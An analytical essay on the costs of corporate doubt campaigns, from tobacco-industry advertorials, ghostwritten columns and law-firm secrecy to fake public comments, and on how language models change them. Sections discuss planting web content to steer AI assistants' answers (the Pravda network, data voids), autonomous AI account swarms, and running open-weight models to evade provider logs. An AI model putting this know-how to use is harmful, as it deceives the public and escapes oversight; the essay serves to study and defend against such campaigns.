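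If Tiderock sent every reprint, postage came to $72,000, or 12 cents a copy. Postage and advertisements together cost $132,000, about $1.25 million in 2026 prices. A 5,000-word article at a dollar a word would cost $5,000 today, less than half of one per cent of that total. The true share must be even lower, because the total excludes printing and the manufacturers' own postage.

In October 1970, the oil company Mobil began paying *The New York Times* to run its opinion articles, according to The Nation's *Why Are ‘The New York Times’ and ‘The Washington Post’ Producing Ads*. Supran and Oreskes (2017), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, report that one of these advertorials, paid articles that look like editorial content, ran every Thursday from 1972 to 2001, at a discounted price of roughly $31,000 each in 2016 dollars. That is about $42,000 each in 2026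 prices, or more than $60 million for some 1,500 advertorials. A professional could write 500 words for about 1 per cent of the price of the space.

Supran and Oreskes found 36 advertorials on climate change. Of the 26 that took a position on whether it was real and caused by humans, 21 (81 per cent) expressed doubt. Of the company's peer-reviewed papers that took a position, 83 per cent accepted that it was. The papers probably had tens to hundreds of readers each, whereas the newspaper had millions. ExxonMobil, which Mobil became part of, denies having suppressed its research. Supran and Oreskes agree that it contributed to climate science, but object that it paid to tell the public something different.

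The advertorials' effect is unclear. In a 1983 internal report quoted by The Nation, Mobil's press office noted a "substantial change" in the newspaper's editorials towards the company's positions. But the staff were assessing their own work, and editors could have changed their minds for other reasons. Better evidence comes from an experiment by Cooper and Nownes, cited by Supran and Oreskes, in which a real ExxonMobil advertorial substantially changed readers' views of an issue's importance.

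Tobacco companies still buy this kind of space. Philip Morris International and Altria spent $11.72 million on corporate advertising, excluding print advertorials, between January 2020 and August 2021, much of it in national newspapers, according to Truth Initiative's *How the tobacco industry uses sponsored content in major media outlets*. *When journalism turns into marketing* (Balantani and Schürch, 2025) describes how Philip Morris paid for articles in several popular Swiss news outlets in 2025, while politicians were debating higher taxes on heated tobacco. The outlets labelled the articles as paid content.

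Sponsored articles do not always carry a label everywhere they appear, and readers do not always register the label when there is one. *Big Tobacco Tries to Buy Your Trust Online*, by the campaign group Expose Tobacco, describes identical Philip Morris content on Reuters and an Indian health news site, of which only Reuters disclosed the funding. Drilled's *Readers for Sale* cites several studies in which people mistook labeled sponsored articles for real reporting. A sponsor that buys an advertorial therefore gets some of the newspaper's credibility along with its readers, which helps explain why companies pay so much for a short article.

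### Getting into the paper for free

A newspaper charges nothing for an opinion column it accepts on merit. In the 1980s the Tobacco Institute used economics professors to get such columns published. SourceWatch's *William C Mitchell*, a wiki page based on the institute's papers, cites a payment schedule from spring 1986. The institute paid $900 for each published column against higher cigarette taxes, and $1,025 if the professor also contacted a member of Congress. Staff at George Mason University received $18,000 for rewriting, editing and research on 18 columns.

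Each column cost about $1,900, or $5,700 in 2026 prices, and more than half of that went to text. If the editing had been free, the institute could have placed 2.1 times as many columns for the same money. Text made up so much of the cost because the newspapers did not charge for the space. The columns argued about a tax, not a scientific finding, but a doubt campaign would probably have paid similar prices.

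Cheaper editing would soon have run into other limits. The institute wanted professors in the home states of particular politicians, and the organizer, James Savarese, charged $5,800 to recruit replacements in five states, or $1,160 per state, which was more than the fee for a column. Editors also had to accept the columns, and professors had to send in a published copy to get paid. If every interest group can produce a competent column in seconds, editors will receive far more of them for the same number of pages.

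Access to national newspapers cost more. Japan Tobacco paid the British philosopher Roger Scruton £4,500 a month. In an October 2001 email to the company, he proposed placing an article every two months in one of eight publications, including *The Wall Street Journal* and the *Financial Times*. If the fee covered only these articles, each would have cost £9,000, or about $24,000 in 2026 prices, though the contract probably covered other advice too. After the arrangement became public, The Independent reported that *The Wall Street Journal* had suspended Scruton for not disclosing the payments. Japan Tobacco could easily have found someone else to write the articles, but it would have been harder to replace a contributor whom editors already published.

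Campaigns also get free coverage by asking journalists for balance. Tobacco in Australia's *Media tactics* lists this among the tobacco industry's methods, along with ghostwritten articles. A language model can draft a spokesperson's reply to a new study within minutes, which could help a small campaign meet a reporter's deadline, though the reporter still has to think the spokesperson is worth quoting.

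### Whether more text finds more readers

Anyone can publish online without paying for space, and researchers disagree about what happens when text also becomes free. In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Simon, Altay and Mercier argue that demand limits how much misinformation people consume. There is already more of it than anyone could read, most people see little of it, and those who look for it can easily find it. Kapoor and Narayanan similarly argue in *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media* (2023) that the hard part of a disinformation campaign is distributing the material, and that generating more does not solve this.

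Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023), in *Generative language models and automated influence operations*, expect larger changes. They argue that cheap text will attract new propagandists, make tactics such as personal chatbots affordable and remove the repeated wording that exposes campaigns. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025; published in *Science* in 2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, go further and argue that automated accounts could build their own audiences.

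Some researchers define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled accounts that keep lasting identities and memories, work towards a shared goal, adapt to responses, need little human supervision and can operate on several platforms. These accounts could join existing communities, like and answer each other's posts, and make a view seem common among people who otherwise disagree. Recommendation systems that reward engagement would then show the posts to more real users. The accounts could also test many versions of a message and spread the ones that work best.

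A thousand accounts that each posted twenty 50-word messages would produce a million words a day, which would cost about 67 cents to generate on GPT-6 Luna or $53 on GPT-6.2 Astra. Processing other people's posts to reply to them would add to the cost. As Musser noted, the accounts often cost more than their content. A platform that keeps deleting them raises that cost.

The main evidence on past operations favours the sceptics. In the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 campaign on Twitter, 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues cite this result but attribute it to the limits of human staff, who could not post often enough or adapt quickly enough. They add that the agency may have wanted to spread distrust as well as change votes. Their explanation is plausible, but nobody has measured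 a swarm like the one they describe, and they say the harms depend on how platforms rank and moderate posts.

The two sides make different assumptions about how platforms rank posts. If a campaign writes 1 per cent of the posts on a subject and readers see a random selection, the campaign gets 1 per cent of their attention. If everyone else writes the same amount, writing ten times as much raises its share to 9 per cent, and writing a thousand times as much raises it to 91 per cent. But platforms do not select at random. If people mostly see accounts they follow, the extra posts go almost unread and the campaign's share of attention barely moves. The campaign would have to gain followers or fool the ranking system, and it cannot do either with text alone.

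The propaganda site DC Weekly fits the sceptics' view, since its greatest successes came from a few carefully prepared stories rather than its many generated articles. Cheap text may matter more for hiding such operations. Platforms look for groups of accounts that behave too similarly for coincidence, but models can vary each account's wording, tone and timing. Schroeder and colleagues also note that platforms have little incentive to search thoroughly, since fake accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue.

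### What it costs to persuade one person

The cost of persuading someone depends on the price of reaching people and the effect of the message. Chen and colleagues estimated this cost for the chatbot and the campaign videos, which they had found about equally persuasive. For the chatbot, they assumed that a conversation has a lasting effect of 5 percentage points, so twenty conversations would persuade one additional person.

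Recruiting unpaid volunteers on Meta's platforms cost $3.68 per conversation, or $74 per person persuaded. Offering a dollar for a conversation lowered the cost to $2.64, or $53 per person persuaded. On Prolific, where people take surveys for money, a conversation would cost about $2.39, or $48 per person persuaded. If running the model were free, the $74 would fall only to $73.

For ordinary campaigning, they used a price of $50 per thousand views of an unskippable YouTube advertisement. They assumed the effect would be 1 per cent of what they had measured in the survey, where people had to watch. On these assumptions, one view in 2,000 persuades someone, at a cost of $100, which makes the chatbot cheaper.

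The comparison depends heavily on the 1 per cent figure, the lowest of their experts' guesses, which had a median of 14 and a high of 60. For the chatbot, they assumed that the whole effect would carry over. The table recalculates their figures under other assumptions.

| Share of survey effect that advertisements keep | Share that conversations keep | Cost per person, advertisements | Cost per person, chatbot |
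|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | $100 | $48–74 |
| 14% | 100% | $7 | $48–74 |
| 60% | 100% | $1.70 | $48–74 |
| 14% | 14% | $7 | $340–530 |

Advertisements are cheaper than any of the three chatbot methods if they keep more than about 2 per cent of the effect measured in surveys. The case for the chatbot therefore depends on a very pessimistic assumption about advertising. Chen and colleagues made this assumption partly because field studies of campaigning often find almost no effect, and they acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect outside a survey.

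The models they tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones persuade better. If a conversation now had three times the effect, the chatbot would cost $16 to $25 per person. It would need seven to ten times the effect to match advertisements at the median guess.

Recruitment also limits scale. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, and conversations with all of them would persuade about 5,500. Showing the paid Meta advertisement to 130 million adults would produce an estimated 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 persuaded people. A month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million viewers and would persuade 21,000 of them by the lowest expert guess and about 294,000 by the median guess.

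People may also resent this kind of contact. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the United States and Britain to imagine being contacted by a campaigner or an AI chatbot. It reports that they reacted more negatively when the contact was meant to persuade them and when it came from AI. Reactions to real messages may differ, but if they are similar, a sponsor would have to either pay more for each conversation or hide its use of AI.

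### Content planted for AI assistants

A doubt campaign whose claims appeared in answers from AI assistants would reach some of the assistants' users without recruiting an audience or buying advertising space. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that six leading assistants had 121 million daily users in March 2025, and OpenAI alone reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026.

Planted text can get into an AI assistant's answer in two ways. Developers train models on large collections of web pages, so text that is online during training can influence what the model later writes. Many assistants also search the web when someone asks a question and summarize what they find, so a new page can affect answers within days. In both cases, the sponsor only has to put the text online. A million 500-word articles would cost about $330 on GPT-6 Luna, though the websites to host them would cost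 more.

The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin sites. Schroeder and colleagues point out that it copies articles across hundreds of domains, has clumsy pages and attracts few human visitors. They infer that it is meant mainly for the software that collects text for language models. This is reasonable evidence of intent but does not show that the method works.

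Two tests in 2025 produced very different results. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33 per cent of the time. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) found that four chatbots repeated disinformation in 5 per cent of answers and referred to the network's sites in 8 per cent, usually with a warning about the source.

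The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. NewsGuard started from false claims the network was spreading and included leading questions, so its figure indicates how often chatbots fail when someone asks about a planted claim. Alyukov and colleagues found that the network's sites appeared mostly in answers to narrow questions that reputable outlets had hardly covered. They attribute this to a "data void", a lack of available information, rather than to successful manipulation of the models.

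If they are right, planted text would do little for a campaign on smoking, where an assistant can find thousands of reliable sources. It could do much more for a campaign on an obscure chemical with a few technical papers and no press coverage. A manufacturer could fill that gap with its own pages before anyone else did. This is the clearest case in which text could replace advertising, because the search tool brings the readers.

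On subjects with more published material, an assistant that gives more weight to established sources would make those sources more valuable to a sponsor. An advertorial on a respected news site might then influence AI answers as well as the site's own readers, particularly if the software collects the text without its advertising label. Expose Tobacco's *Big Tobacco May Be Influencing AI-Generated Content Online* warns that models may have learned from decades of industry-funded science, company statements and advertorials. The group also suspects promotion on the discussion site Reddit, which AI developers use as a source, but concedes that a link to the industry is difficult to prove. It does not measure how much of this material appears in AI answers.

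What AI assistants say about tobacco does not so far suggest that the industry has captured them. In an informal 2026 test, one writer asked free versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok ten questions about smoking and nicotine. The writer judged 28 of the 40 answers to contain at least one inaccuracy and 35 to be at least slightly misleading. But the errors mostly overstated the risks of alternatives to cigarettes, which is the opposite of what Philip Morris would want. Seven of the eight answers about heated tobacco exaggerated how much remains unknown.

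The test is weak evidence, since one person scored the answers against their own reading of the research, asked each question only once per assistant, and did not trace the errors to their sources. Still, it shows that even without a campaign, an assistant can make a question look more open than it is. Models tend to add caveats, which would benefit a sponsor defending a product against an established finding.

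### When people stop believing anything

A flood of text might help a doubt campaign even if nobody believed it. Schroeder and colleagues warn that people could lose trust in all online speech once they know that machines may produce much of it, and that some operators might welcome exposure for this reason. A sponsor that only wants a finding to look unsettled would gain if the public stopped trusting both the company and the scientists.

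A simple calculation gives an idea of how much a doubt campaign would gain from general distrust. Suppose a reader is undecided about whether a product is harmful, and 90 per cent of genuine reports are right. One report of harm makes a reader who trusts it 90 per cent sure that the product is harmful. A reader who thinks half of all reports are fabrications, equally likely to report harm or no harm, becomes only 70 per cent sure. After four such reports, the trusting reader is more than 99.9 per cent sure and the suspicious one about 97 per cent. General distrust would therefore most weaken belief in findings that people have heard about only once or twice, and would hardly affect what they believe about smoking and lung cancer.

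Distrust also weakens the sponsor's own reports. A reader who hears one report from each side stays undecided at any level of trust, so a campaign that relies on a few respected scientists could lose as much as it gains.

Some experiments support the concern. Vaccari and Chadwick, in *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020), showed about 2,000 British people versions of a fabricated video of Barack Obama. The deceptive versions did not make people more likely to be misled, but they left more people uncertain, and that uncertainty lowered their trust in news on social media. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (2024), Altay and Gilardi found that labeling headlines as AI-generated made American and British participants rate them as less accurate, even when the headlines were true or written by a person. These experiments used a video and explicit labels, whereas most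 generated text online is unlabeled and readers may not notice it.

*GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2025) describes a field experiment in which some readers of the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* tried to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones. The exercise lowered their trust in news, including the newspaper's own. But they then visited its website more often and were more likely to keep their subscriptions, a response that would work against a doubt campaign. They probably responded this way because a source that checks its material had become more useful to them.

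The readers in that experiment already had a newspaper they relied on. People without one might give up on the news, and Schroeder and colleagues expect some people to do that and others to retreat to established outlets. If many people retreat to those outlets, a campaign will need access to them more than before, and will have to buy space in them or find contributors their editors will publish.

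## Secrecy and legal risk

When Japan Tobacco's payments to Roger Scruton became public, the company lost a contributor whom national newspapers had been willing to print. A sponsor can treat this risk as an annual cost equal to the probability of exposure that year multiplied by the resulting loss. A 5 per cent chance of losing $10 million costs $500,000 a year on average, about as much as ICE's whole test campaign. Language models mainly affect the probability of exposure, which they can raise or lower.

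### Law firms as a shield

In American lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents from the other through discovery. Attorney-client privilege exempts confidential exchanges between lawyers and clients about legal advice, so the cigarette companies put lawyers in charge of work that had little to do with law. Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* describes how the law firms Covington & Burling and Jacob & Medinger chose and paid for research. Some projects examined genes, stress or low-protein diets, which drew attention away from smoking. Guardino and Daynard found in *Tobacco industry lawyers as “disease vectors”* that company lawyers also tried to bring sensitive documents under privilege and told in-house scientists not to publish potentially damaging results.

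In February 1986 J. K. Wells, the corporate counsel of Brown & Williamson, wrote that its affiliate British American Tobacco should "cease producing information in Canada, Germany, Brazil and other places" if that information would help plaintiffs. This advice went further than hiding documents, because it would prevent the creation of information that could later leak.

A scientific board screened the ordinary grants of the Council for Tobacco Research, formerly the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. The council's "Special Projects" bypassed the board and were directed by the tobacco companies' lawyers. According to passages of Judge Kessler's opinion reproduced in SourceWatch's *CTR Special Projects*, the companies paid $18.27 million into this fund between 1966 and October 1990, about $740,000 a year. They mainly wanted friendly witnesses for Congress, regulators and the courts. When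 the Tobacco Institute quoted scientists paid from the fund in press releases, it presented them as independent and left out the payments.

A separate fund, Special Account No. 4, paid for expert witnesses and consultants. At a meeting in January 1978, participants were advised not to discuss the account's details in writing and to telephone with any questions. A letter the following month reminded the companies' lawyers not to keep notes on developing witnesses. The letter later became evidence in Kessler's court.

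### Keeping the sponsor at a distance

In the late 1980s, Philip Morris and Covington & Burling planned a European network of scientists known as the Whitecoat Project. Tobacco Tactics' *Influencing Science* describes the method from notes that Sharon Boyse of British American Tobacco took when Philip Morris explained it to British companies in 1988. Philip Morris wanted scientists who had never worked with a tobacco company. Other scientists or lawyers, not company staff, asked candidates whether they were interested in indoor air quality. They did not mention tobacco at that stage, so a candidate who declined could not expose the sponsor. Lawyers would then filter the research to remove sensitive subjects.

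Companies also paid consultants in Southeast Asia through Covington & Burling, according to *A Systematic Review of Tobacco Industry Tactics in Southeast Asia*. The companies encouraged the consultants to seek research assignments from government bodies, which made the group look more credible.

A more recent case used a research contractor instead of a law firm. *Keep it a secret* (Braznell, Laurence and colleagues, 2024) examines 24 documents from a former employee of Philip Morris's Japanese affiliate. Between 2017 and 2019, the affiliate funded a Kyoto University study of smoking cessation through the contractor CMIC. Emails suggest that everyone involved knew where the money came from. Braznell and colleagues found no publication from the study, but two of the academics later declared funding from CMIC in another paper without mentioning Philip Morris. A declaration that names only the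 contractor can be literally true and still hide the sponsor.

The affiliate also paid a consultancy 3 million yen (about £20,000) a month between 2014 and 2019, or about £1.2 million over five years, to build relationships with leading scientists and promote the company's research. Employees had instructions to keep the arrangement "a secret", and those in charge limited what they told the company's legal department. Staff apparently saw the lawyers as an obstacle to concealment, though in the 1980s lawyers had organized it.

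### What exposure cost the cigarette companies

The 1998 settlement with 46 states dissolved the Council for Tobacco Research, the Tobacco Institute and the Center for Indoor Air Research (Matthes, Fabbri and colleagues, 2023, *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*). It also required the tobacco companies to make large payments, but these settled claims for the cost of treating smokers, so only part of the money can count as a price for deception. The companies soon replaced some of the dissolved organizations. *Tobacco in Australia* lists several replacements, including an institute funded by British American Tobacco and Brown & Williamson and a Philip Morris programme for outside research. Kessler's 2006 judgment then barred American tobacco companies from re-creating the dissolved organizations themselves.

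That judgment came from a lawsuit under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, best known for its use against organized crime. The government first sought $280 billion in past profits, according to California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies*. In 2005 an appeals court ruled that the law did not allow this. The government then asked for $130 billion for a programme to help smokers quit, and later cut its total demand to $14.5 billion. Kessler identified 145 acts of racketeering, but ordered the companies to publish corrective statements instead of paying. FindLaw counted 20 pages on the remedy in the 1,683-page opinion and judged that it had not impressed the market. The statements began to appear only in November 2017, after 11 years of appeals, according to *Exposing current tobacco industry lobbying, contributions, meals, and gifts* (Rotman, Ballweg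 and Gray, 2022).

Destroying evidence brought a quicker but smaller penalty. In 2004 the court found that eleven Philip Morris executives had violated its order to preserve documents. It fined the company $250,000 per executive, $2.75 million in total, and barred all eleven from testifying, according to the Justice Department's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies*.

The long delays made exposure less costly for the companies. In 1953, a company that discounted future money at 5 per cent a year would have valued a dollar lost in 1998 at 11 cents. The executives who met at the Plaza Hotel were also unlikely to be in charge when the companies had to pay.

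Some losses were not financial. Matthes and colleagues note that several journals now refuse research sponsored by the tobacco industry, and that funders such as Cancer Research UK keep the work they fund free of links to it. These rules make it harder for the industry to get scientists' names behind its claims. The industry's partners can suffer too. According to *The Conspiracy Theory and Tobacco Litigation* (Solberg, 1997), an executive of the American Medical Association told the Tobacco Institute in 1971 that their joint research programme was "a great liability" to the association. When the funding ended in 1973, both sides agreed not to make a formal statement about it.

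### What fake comments cost the vendors

New York settled with three of the firms behind the fake net neutrality comments in 2021 and with three more in 2023. The payments combined penalties with disgorgement, which means giving up the gains from wrongdoing. The figures in the table come from Insurance Journal (2023), except Fluent's payment, which comes from Shepardson (2021). They include payments to a Californian prosecutor and the state of Colorado.

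| Vendor | Fake comments or responses | Payment | Payment per comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent | 4.8 million | $3.7 million | 77 cents |
| Opt-Intelligence and React2Media | 579,000 | About $700,000 | $1.21 |
| LCX | 1.5 million | $500,000 | 33 cents |
| Ifficient | 840,000 | $85,000 | 10 cents |
| Lead ID | 1.5 million | $30,000 | 2 cents |

The penalties totalled about $5 million, more than the $4.2 million that the broadband coalition spent on the campaign. But the vendors could not have been certain of getting caught. If they had received the whole $4.2 million and faked the comments at no cost, a $5 million penalty would have cancelled their expected profit only if the chance of punishment was at least 84 per cent. This calculation understates their gains because several of the firms had also faked responses in other campaigns. LCX supplied invented responses for about 900,000 comments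 to the Environmental Protection Agency and an offshore energy regulator. Fluent said that its settlement would have "little impact" on how it served clients, partly because it had already made most of the required changes.

The coalition paid no penalty. Techdirt's *NY AG Doles Out Wrist Slap Fine To Companies* (2023) criticized the second announcement for not even naming the companies that had paid for the campaign. Hiring vendors therefore left the legal risk with the firms that did the faking.

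Using a model to vary the wording of the comments would have done little to reduce that risk. The vendors got into trouble for using real people's identities without consent, and one had copied details stolen in a data breach, according to Fortune.

### How many people have to keep quiet

If each of n insiders has a probability p of leaking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is:

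1 − (1 − p)^n

Here 1 − p is the chance that one person stays silent, and (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that all n people do. The table uses an assumed value of 1 per cent for p.

| Insiders | Chance of a leak in one year | Chance of a leak in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39% | 99% |
| 45 | 36% | 99% |
| 33 | 28% | 96% |
| 5 | 5% | 39% |

If a leak would cost $10 million, cutting the number of insiders from 50 to 5 lowers the expected loss in the first year from $3.9 million to about $500,000. That is far more than ICE could have saved on writing. But replacing writers can cut the number to five only if nearly all the insiders are writers. If writers make up a tenth to a third of them, roughly the same as text's share of the budget, replacing every writer leaves 33 to 45 people and a yearly leak risk of 28 to 36 per cent.

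The people who exposed the tobacco industry were not its writers. Solberg's list includes Jeffrey Wigand, a former research chief at Brown & Williamson; three former Philip Morris scientists; a shift manager from a cigarette factory; and Merrell Williams, a paralegal accused of removing secret documents from a law firm that represented Brown & Williamson. Sending papers through law firms helped keep them out of court but also gave more people access to them. Language models might replace some paralegals as well as writers, but a campaign would still need its scientists, lawyers and allies.

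The formula assumes that one person's decision to leak does not affect the chance that anyone else will. In practice, a lawsuit, a round of dismissals or a first leak can affect many insiders at once. Suppose p is 0.5 per cent in nine years out of ten and 5.5 per cent in the tenth, which still averages 1 per cent. The average yearly chance of a leak among 50 people falls from 39 to 29 per cent, while among five it hardly changes. Assuming independence therefore exaggerates the benefit of a smaller staff. Leaks also tend to come in clusters, as they did in the tobacco industry in the mid-1990s, which the formula does not capture.

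The figure of 1 per cent is only an illustration, and some secrets last much longer than it implies. In 1964 two British tobacco researchers wrote a report on how American companies were defending themselves against lawsuits, and it stayed secret for 32 years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *British Paper Details U.S. Anti-Smoking Defense*. At a yearly risk of 1 per cent per person, five people would have about a 20 per cent chance of keeping a secret that long, and 50 people would have about one chance in ten million. Either very few people had access to the report or the yearly risk per person was much lower than 1 per cent. For 50 people to have an even chance of keeping a secret for 32 years, that risk would have to be about 0.04 per cent.

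### Provider logs and private models

Litigation can expose a campaign even if no insider leaks. If a court forces disclosure with probability q in a given year, and each of n staff leaks with probability p, the chance of exposure by either route is 1 − (1 − q)(1 − p)^n. With q at 5 per cent and p at 1 per cent, cutting the staff from 50 to 5 lowers that chance from 43 to 10 per cent. About half of the remaining risk comes from litigation and does not depend on the number of staff.

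A commercial language model can add to this remaining risk, because its provider may keep logs of prompts and outputs that could expose an operation even if no insider talks. OpenAI and other providers have published accounts of influence operations they identified from their own records. These accounts cover only the operations the providers noticed, so nobody can estimate the chance of detection from them.

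The tobacco lawyers could avoid a paper trail by telephoning each other, but anyone who uses a commercial model sends every instruction to another company's computers. If that company keeps a log, it can be better evidence than a witness because it preserves the exact instructions. Published text can also expose what a model was told to do, as when notes that a model left in DC Weekly's articles revealed the slant that the site's operators had asked for.

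Providers would probably find a doubt campaign harder to spot than a network of fake accounts. A request to summarize a paper or list the weaknesses of a study looks the same whether it comes from a chemical company or a graduate student. The provider's logs would matter more if someone already suspected the sponsor and a court ordered the provider to hand them over, though their usefulness would depend on how long the provider had kept them. Even a small extra risk can outweigh the saving on text. For a potential loss of $10 million, one more percentage point of yearly risk adds $100,000 to expected yearly losses, over four times the low estimate of ICE's total spending on writing.

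A campaign can avoid the provider's log by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. In a small campaign, the savings on text would not cover the $600 that Musser allowed for adapting such a model. But if exposure would cost $10 million, the same $600 is worth spending if it lowers the chance of exposure by just 0.006 percentage points. A sponsor with a lot to lose would have a reason to run its own model even for a few dozen documents.

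Running a model privately still leaves traces. If the sponsor rents a computer, its owner may keep records. Drafts and instructions saved on the sponsor's machines are subject to legal discovery like any other document, and deleting them in violation of a court order can bring a penalty like the one Philip Morris paid. Setting up the model also adds an insider, who in a small team may be able to see everything. In the 1990s a whistleblower had to copy a few thousand pages from Brown & Williamson's files, whereas one member of a five-person team could copy every draft and instruction onto a memory stick.

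## Which defences to fund first

A sponsor that can generate text for free still has to find scientists who will sign it, people who appear to agree with it, an audience, and a way to hide its involvement. The most useful defences make one of these harder to get. They should also work when nobody can tell generated text from a person's, and place little burden on honest participants. If a sponsor only wants delay, it benefits when officials stop trusting genuine comments, so a defence that drives real people away can help the sponsor.

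### Detectors of AI text

A detector estimates whether a machine wrote a text. It targets the text, which is the cheapest input to a doubt campaign, and it fails once generated text reads like a person's. Even a perfect detector would probably have missed the largest cases of fake comments. The invented comments on net neutrality predated ChatGPT, those on vape flavors followed four templates, and the fake responses on disposable vapes in Britain contained no text.

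Even a correct result would not have shown EU officials whether a comment on tobacco rules came from Philip Morris's tool or from someone who had decided on their own to use a chatbot.

A detector's false positives matter most when few comments are machine-written, because they make up a larger share of the comments it flags. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 comments, 50 of them generated, and its detector catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It flags 45 generated comments and 9 or 10 genuine ones, so about one in six flagged comments is genuine. If light editing of the generated comments cuts the detection rate to 20 per cent, about half the flagged comments are genuine.

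California's new law on AI in public comments, SB 1159, allows agencies to use detectors, but this will not help them much with letters. The law refers to tools that AI companies must provide under an earlier act. *SB 1159 (Cabaldon)* (2026), an analysis written for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes these as tools for checking whether audio, images or video came from a particular company's system, which leaves out text.

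The rest of the law is more useful, because it depends on who sent a comment, not how it reads. Under the law, an AI system is not a "person" or "member of the public" with a right to comment, and nobody may knowingly use AI to give the false impression that a real person has contacted an agency. People may still use AI for their own comments if they send no more than an ordinary person would. The bill passed the Assembly by 74 votes to 0 and the Senate by 37 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026), and the governor approved it on 30 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), which reproduces the text, notes that most Californian bills take effect on 1 January of the following year.

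Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition opposed the bill in June, arguing that it raised barriers to participation without doing much about fraud. The committee then proposed adding the permission for personal use and the ban on false representation, which met part of the objection. However, the section containing the ban sets no penalty of its own. The law also allows a sponsor to recruit thousands of real people and have a tool write a letter for each.

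### Screening by how responses arrive

The British health department caught the fake responses on vapes by checking how respondents moved through the online form and which IP addresses they used. This screening is cheap, works without analysing the text of responses and requires no extra effort from genuine respondents. It also makes faking public support with invented people more expensive.

A careful sender could get around this screening by filling in the form page by page, at a human pace, from many connections. This costs more than sending answers straight to the server, but a campaign with a budget like the broadband industry's $4.2 million could probably afford it. The British sender had not tried this, so the department's success is weak evidence that screening would work against a better-prepared opponent. Screening also doesn't stop submissions from real people whom a company has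 recruited.

Screening can also exclude genuine respondents, because staff in one hospital or residents of one care home may share an IP address and answer on the same afternoon. The department kept its methods partly secret, so outsiders could not estimate how many such people it excluded. Publishing the rules would help later campaigns evade them. A reasonable compromise would be to let an independent statistician see the data and publish an error rate.

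### Real vapers called bots

Defences that exclude suspected bots risk excluding real people, who have been mistaken for bots before. In October 2019, while the US government was considering a ban on flavored e-cigarettes, the nonprofit Public Good Projects released an analysis of 1,288,378 tweets about e-cigarettes and tobacco, concluding that bots "posing as passionate pro-vaping individuals" had probably produced nearly 80 per cent of them. According to BuzzFeed News' *A Fight Over Vaping “Bots” Is Blazing While E-Cigarette Bans Loom*, a reporter showed Amelia Howard, a graduate student and vaping advocate, a draft that described five accounts as examples of bots. Howard knew or had met the people behind at least four of them.

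The nonprofit removed that section before publication because, according to its director, Joe Smyser, readers could still identify the accounts despite attempts to hide their names. He said the analysis had looked for automation, and that a real person who set an account to retweet certain hashtags might count as a "cyborg". That term fairly describes some accounts, but newspaper readers would not have understood "bot" to include a former smoker who had automated some retweets.

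Five hand-picked examples cannot give an error rate for more than a million tweets, and the overall figure may have been close. In a 2017 study, Jon-Patrick Allem of the University of Southern California attributed about 70 per cent of e-cigarette tweets to bots. He thought the new number was plausible but said nobody could accept it as it stood without a detailed method. His study used roughly 1,000 characteristics of bot accounts and published its code, whereas the nonprofit used about 100 signs and did not fully describe them.

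The accusation had political consequences whether or not it was accurate. Vapers responded with the hashtag #NotABot, and some spread conspiracy theories about public health officials. A false accusation of this kind gives people a real reason to distrust health authorities, and a sponsor would otherwise have to pay to create that distrust. An agency that rejects a comment as automated should therefore tell the sender and offer an easy way to object.

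### Asking the senders

The most direct check is to ask people whether they sent the comment that carries their name. Southern California's air district tried this after receiving more than 20,000 emails about gas appliances. According to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, the district contacted about 175 people and five replied, three of whom said they had not sent the comment.

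Three denials in five replies is 60 per cent, but with so few replies the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. This range is the 95 per cent interval, the set of true shares that the sample does not rule out. If the true share were at the lower end, three or more denials in five replies would occur only 2.5 per cent of the time, and if it were at the upper end, three or fewer would be equally rare.

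The number of replies needed for a margin of error m is:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

Here p is the share of denials, and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95 per cent confidence. Because n is largest when p is one half, planners use that value when they do not know the share. For a margin of 5 percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.0025, or about 385 replies. With one reply for every 35 people contacted, as in California, the district would have had to write to nearly 13,500 people, two thirds of the senders.

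Even 385 replies would not have settled the matter, because people choose whether to reply. Someone who discovers a forged letter in their name may be angry enough to answer, while someone who sent the letter has nothing to add. But victims of forgery could also be less likely to reply, if the forgers used old lists full of abandoned email addresses. In each row of the table, 3 per cent of the people contacted reply and 60 per cent of the replies are denials.

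| True share of forged emails | Reply rate among people who did not write | Reply rate among people who did | Denials among replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9% | 1.5% | 60% |
| 60% | 3% | 3% | 60% |
| 90% | 2% | 12% | 60% |

A larger sample would bring the estimate closer to 60 per cent in all three cases, and the district could not tell which row it was in. This is non-response bias, and only a higher reply rate reduces it. Suppose half the people who reply deny having written. With 385 replies from 13,500 people, the forged share among those contacted could be anywhere from 1 to 99 per cent, depending on the people who stayed silent. If the district instead chose 200 senders at random and followed up by telephone, letter and visit until 160 had answered, the range would be 40 to 60 per cent, plus some sampling error. A small survey with persistent follow-up would be a much better use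 of funds than a mass mailing.

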